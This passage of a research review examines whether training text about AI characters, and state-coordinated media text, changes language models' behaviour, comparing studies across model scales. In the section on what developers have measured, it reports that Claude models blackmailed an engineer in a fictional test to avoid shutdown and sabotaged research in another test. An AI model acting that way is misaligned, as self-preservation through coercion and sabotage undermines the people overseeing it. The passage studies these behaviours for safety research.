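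The two studies agree where they overlap. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment only with multiple-choice questions, and the larger model responded in the same direction on those questions. But the inference from such questions to a model's behaviour in conversation or at work did not hold.

### Why the effect did not spread

The amount of text, its late insertion, the reasoning training and the lack of safety training could explain why the effect in the larger experiment was small overall. But these were the same in every test, so they can't by themselves explain why the effect showed up on one kind of test and not on another. The most likely reason is that some tests resembled the documents less than others did. A model that has learned how AI characters choose between two options in a story may not apply this when it is debugging code.

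The amount of text does not convincingly explain the small effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, 500 million tokens added at the end of training changed the answers more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout it did. A larger model trained on a larger corpus may need more text, but 340 million tokens were enough to affect its answers to the original questions.

The evidence on late insertion is mixed. In the open models, late text had the largest effect before post-training, but positive text lasted better if the model had received it throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clearer advantage for early text. They had a language model write short first-person reflections on about 10 per cent of the documents in a corpus, judging each document by a written set of principles. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on these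 reflections, either throughout pretraining or only at the end. Only the models that received the reflections from the start made safer choices on unfamiliar dilemmas about AI risk. But adding the reflections at the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

This would fit the weak results for positive text in the larger model. But each reflection followed a special token reserved for the assistant's voice, which tied its content to the assistant's later answers. Someone writing a web page can't mark text this way, so the advantage of early text may not extend to ordinary articles.

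Reasoning training is a more plausible cause. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained the models on the task itself, using only cases in which both motives lead to the same crew, and tested them on cases in which the motives conflict.

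When the models learned the task from example answers, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points over a control model. When they learned it by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

Reinforcement learning does not always weaken such effects. Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the benefits of training on documents about good AI behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning. They rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushes a model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's experiment rewarded correct mathematics and code. This may explain why the results differed, but neither study tested it by changing only the rewards.

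Leaving out safety training could have hidden an effect as well as exposed one. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the early reflections led to safer choices on the AI-risk dilemmas only if the post-training examples expressed the same values in the same voice. Commercial models receive extensive safety training, and some of it might bring out what they learned from positive documents.

Post-training can also override the effect of earlier training. Baines and colleagues trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter. The model then followed the charter in 90 per cent of the conflicting cases. When they repeated the last stage of training with 164 of its 8,192 examples (2 per cent) favouring the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

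If this holds for advice about products, a few hundred post-training examples that name the cheapest supplier could remove most of the Tarnbeck articles' effect on recommendations. The chatbot might still describe the pumps as excellent. An audit that measured only the chatbot's opinions of the company would then overestimate how often it recommends the company to customers.

### What developers have measured

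Developers could in principle avoid the proxy problem by experimenting on their own models. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that safety training had not covered models that act through software tools, so the models relied on what they had learned about AI in pretraining. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

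Two results support this account. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage research, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, presumably because safety training had linked good behaviour to that name. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude and on stories about admirable AI characters. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail.

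This is good evidence that pretraining-style text can change how a commercial developer's model behaves as an agent, which OpenAI's averages had not shown. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever the cause. OpenAI's blackmail test is slight evidence that negative portrayals of AI were not the cause, since the model trained on negative documents did no worse than the one trained without them. But ordinary pretraining had presumably exposed both models to many sinister AI characters already, so another 340 million tokens may have had little effect.

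Measuring the influence of the existing stories would require removing them from the corpus and training again. The filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters comes closest to this. The experiments on Claude only added text, so the public explanation for Claude's blackmail remains an inference.

### When small models predict larger ones

Small models can be fairly good guides to simple memorisation in larger ones. In the Pythia family, as described earlier, the pattern of memorisation in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in one with 12 billion. Broader behaviour is harder to predict. Minder and colleagues ran their experiment at two scales. The table shows how many percentage points better the models did with reflections from the start than with them only at the end.

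| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar dilemmas about AI risk | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the written principles | about 7 | 14 |
| All questions about the written principles | A clear gain | About the same gain |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | None | None |

Compared with models that never received the reflections, the gain on the AI-risk dilemmas was about 2 points for the smaller models and 18 for the larger ones. A team that could afford only the smaller models would probably have concluded that the reflections didn't help with unfamiliar dilemmas. The larger models had both more parameters and more training text, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the larger gain.

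Baines and colleagues saw a similar threshold. Their documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but did affect models with 12, 27 and 110 billion. A small number of conflicting examples weakened the effect in all three larger models. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

The effect of training on fiction may also differ between open and commercial models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, stories with kind AI characters helped far less than documents modelled on the test questions. Tice and colleagues suspect that models of this size cannot apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. In Claude, training on just 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. The stories and tests also differed, so model size is only one possible explanation.

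The evidence does not show that effects always grow with scale. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B, predicts substantially larger effects in the leading commercial models, on the grounds that GPT-4o is far more prone than open models to a different training effect. OpenAI's small differences do not support this prediction. In the language audits by Waight and colleagues, the larger model from each company had the larger gap between Chinese and English answers about China, but each company's models also differed in their training data and post-training.

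A null result from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would be unaffected. A positive result shows that the text can have an effect, but a commercial model's later training may remove that effect, and it may not appear in other kinds of task. For the Tarnbeck articles, a researcher could train models of three sizes and give each three tasks: describing the company, advising a farmer on which pump to buy, and ordering parts for an irrigation system as an agent. If only the descriptions changed, and they changed at every size, the researcher could reasonably expect a similar change in a commercial model's descriptions but not in its orders.

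### Combining imperfect studies

Since no proxy matches its target, researchers can study the question using several methods with different weaknesses, which is called triangulation. Waight and colleagues explicitly take this approach. They state that none of their six studies is decisive and that each has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results together. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation.

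| Study | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official wording in an open corpus | Companies could easily have collected such text | They may have filtered it out |
| 2. Commercial models complete official phrases | The wording reached their training data | It may not have changed their opinions |
| 3. An open model trained on state news | Such text can make answers more favourable | Its effect when diluted and followed by a company's post-training |
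| 4. Chinese and English answers compared | Commercial models show the expected pattern | Public opinion or safety training could produce it |
| 5. The same comparison with real users' prompts | The pattern reaches users | The same alternatives as in study 4 |
| 6. The comparison in 37 countries | The pattern follows press freedom | Other differences between the countries |

The first three studies form a chain. State media can influence a commercial model through training only if the text was available, the company trained on it and it has an effect under the company's conditions. Suppose these steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. The probability that all three hold is their product, about 0.66. More evidence for the first two steps could raise it to at most 0.7.

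Studies 4 to 6 test predictions instead. Their value depends on how much better the proposed explanation predicts the results than a rival does:

**odds after the result = odds before × P(result | state media) / P(result | rival)**

Suppose the rival explanation is the earlier objection that Chinese speakers write more warmly about China. A warmer answer in Chinese might have a probability of 0.9 if state media influenced the model and 0.6 under the rival explanation, which multiplies the odds of state media influence by only 1.5. The lack of a similar gap in the freest countries is more informative. If its probability is 0.8 under state media influence and 0.2 under the rival explanation, it multiplies the odds by four.

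Multiplying the two factors to get six would be correct only if the results were independent under each explanation. They are not fully independent, because the fourth and sixth studies used the same question templates, and the model-judged audits in all three used the same four commercial models. If safety training makes those models more cautious about criticising governments in some languages, that caution could affect all three studies. The third study is valuable partly because it does not have this problem.

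Two further checks make some rival explanations less likely, though both have weaknesses. The researchers asked about the United States and China in the 37 countries' languages and did not find the same trend, so models do not simply give more favourable answers about every government in the languages of countries with little press freedom. They also ran a small study of public health information, covering 41 vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. It suggested that official text can shape answers on a subject where political loyalty is a less likely explanation.

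The argument is weakest where it connects the third study to the commercial audits. Waight and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how closely their extra training resembles what companies do. This uncertainty matters because, in the experiments on misbehaving AI, later training reversed one effect and nearly erased another. There are also some reasons to think the connection holds. The audit questions are about leaders and institutions, which state media write about constantly, and effects on questions close to the training text survived even in OpenAI's model. State-coordinated wording also appeared in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. That is roughly comparable to the 1 per cent of tokens that changed the 6.9-billion-parameter models, although most of the matched documents only partly overlap with official text.

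A stronger test would be to train bilingual models from scratch, half on an ordinary corpus and half on the same corpus with state-coordinated text replaced by other Chinese writing on the same subjects. All would receive the same post-training. The test would be informative only if the ordinary models were warmer about China in Chinese than in their other language. If the models trained without state text showed an equally large gap, that would be strong evidence against the proposed explanation. The removal would also have to cover paraphrases and state media outside the two collections. At $35,000 a run, three models of each kind would cost about $210,000.

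A company could more easily check its own checkpoints for a language gap. If the gap appeared only after post-training, that would count against the explanation.

Based on this explanation, Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a very large amount of text, words its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Tarnbeck's English-language website might word its ideas consistently but would not meet the other conditions. If such sites influenced models as much as state media do, these conditions would need revising.

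The explanation could still be correct even if future models showed no language gap. A company could remove the gap by translating every Chinese question into English before the model answers it, and the model's English answers might still reflect state media.
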